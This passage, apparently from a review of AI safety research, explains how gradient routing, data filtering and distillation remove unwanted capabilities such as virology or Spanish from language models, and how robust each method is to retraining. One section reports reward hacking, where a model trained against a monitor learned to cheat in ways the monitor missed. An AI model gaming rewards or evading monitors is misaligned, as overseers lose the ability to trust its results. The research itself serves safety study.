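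Routing is more tolerant of missed texts. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The remaining parts had therefore learned less than 1% of what an ordinary model would have learned from the missed text. This leakage shrank as they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

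The likely explanation is that the reserved parts learn Spanish from the labelled texts and the model then uses mainly those parts to process the unlabelled ones, so training on the unlabelled texts mainly changes the same parts. Measurements of the gradients support this. But Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, saw no strong separation of this kind in their exploratory experiments, so the explanation is still uncertain.

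Roland and colleagues tested routing in larger models, with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each MLP layer for every subject they might want to remove. Most of their experiments on real texts used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch on any combination of these modules, so trusted virologists could have a version that includes virology while the public gets one without it. Training a separate model on filtered data for each of the five versions they tested would have taken five times as much compute.

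They measured performance by how much ordinary training a model would need to predict a subject equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model does as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Scores for removed subjects are never close to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with every subject. In a test on children's stories, one excluded topic scored 0.65 with filtering and 0.61 with its module ablated.

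In the 800-million-parameter model, ablating modules worked about as well as filtering, even after retraining on about 500,000 tokens of each removed subject. The same retraining mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training. Filtering is the better standard only when the labels are good, because when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, the removed subjects scored 0.60 with ablated modules and 0.85 with filtering.

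The advantage of removing a subject early also grew with model size. As Roland and colleagues increased the size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both filtered models and models with ablated modules fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects. The trend is less certain at the two largest sizes, where they trained only one model of each kind.

Developers can also add the capability later. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the four subjects, then trained a small add-on for each. With complete labels, this worked about as well as routing, but it did worse when half the labels were missing or when they used several add-ons together. Its advantage is that the main model never learns the unwanted subject from texts the developer has labelled as being about it.

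### Distilling an unlearned model

Routing and filtering require a developer to act before the model learns the capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied a method for models that already have it. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one.

They first fine-tuned a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information, which is an ideal target for unlearning. A few steps of further fine-tuning still brought the capability back. They then trained a student with random weights to imitate an unlearned model. The student learned the wanted behaviour without the unwanted capability, and the removal was much harder to reverse. Models that behave alike can therefore differ greatly in how fast they relearn the capability, so behavioural tests alone cannot establish the part of premise 3 about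 further training.

The student resists relearning because it starts without the old model's weights. The unlearned model may still contain a suppressed route to the capability, but the student learns only from that model's outputs, from which unlearning has mostly removed the capability. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model to partly damage its weights, then training the copy to imitate the unlearned model. This made unlearning more robust on a standard set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

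Distillation removes a capability by rebuilding much of the model, which is a much larger change than ablating a few components. But it may be more realistic when the developer did not foresee the problem before training.

### Routing a disposition

Ward and colleagues adapted routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. The model could cheat in three ways, and a monitor detected only one of them. When they penalised the detected cheating, the model learned to cheat in another way about 26% of the time. With routing, training on detected cheating changed only a removable module. The model cheated on up to 38% of the puzzles with the module in place, but almost never after they ablated it.

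They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of programming tasks, some of which included cheating. After they ablated the module, the model did not cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even when they instructed it to. These tests measured the models' tendency to cheat and did not check whether they could still learn to. Ward and colleagues add that routing can fail if the module learns only the kind of cheating the monitor detects, and that ablating the module can also remove useful skills it has learned.

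### Whether training can secure premise 3

No removal satisfies premise 3 if it means that no amount of further training can restore a capability, because even a model trained on strictly filtered data can learn biology from enough biology articles. A more reasonable standard is that the altered model be no easier to teach than one that never had the capability. The Wikipedia model met this standard, and Roland and colleagues' larger models came close in a shorter test.

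Removing a capability reliably is harder after training, because any part of the model could have learned the subject. A developer who finds and ablates one set of components that supports the capability has to show that no others do. Routing, which trains separate modules to hold knowledge of the subject, prevents most of these alternatives from forming, so the developer has less to find, but it doesn't guarantee that none exist. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches of text on the restricted subjects also updated the main part of the model, to help it use the modules. Only the relearning test shows that the main part retained little of the capability.

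Premise 4, that the model can do without whatever else the ablated parts do, depends on how separately the model represents wanted and unwanted knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods the same and changed only the model. Models that represented the two kinds of knowledge more separately lost less useful knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. This supports training models to keep them separate, but Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

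Roland and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone build a weapon. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The leading models are much larger than any in these experiments, and adding routing to their training would be complicated.

A person can also put the missing information in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect filtered models and those with ablated parts to be vulnerable to this. A very capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what it still knows. A relearning test on a small model would not reveal that risk, so the developer of a large model would also have to test whether the large model can solve dangerous problems with help from documents and tools.
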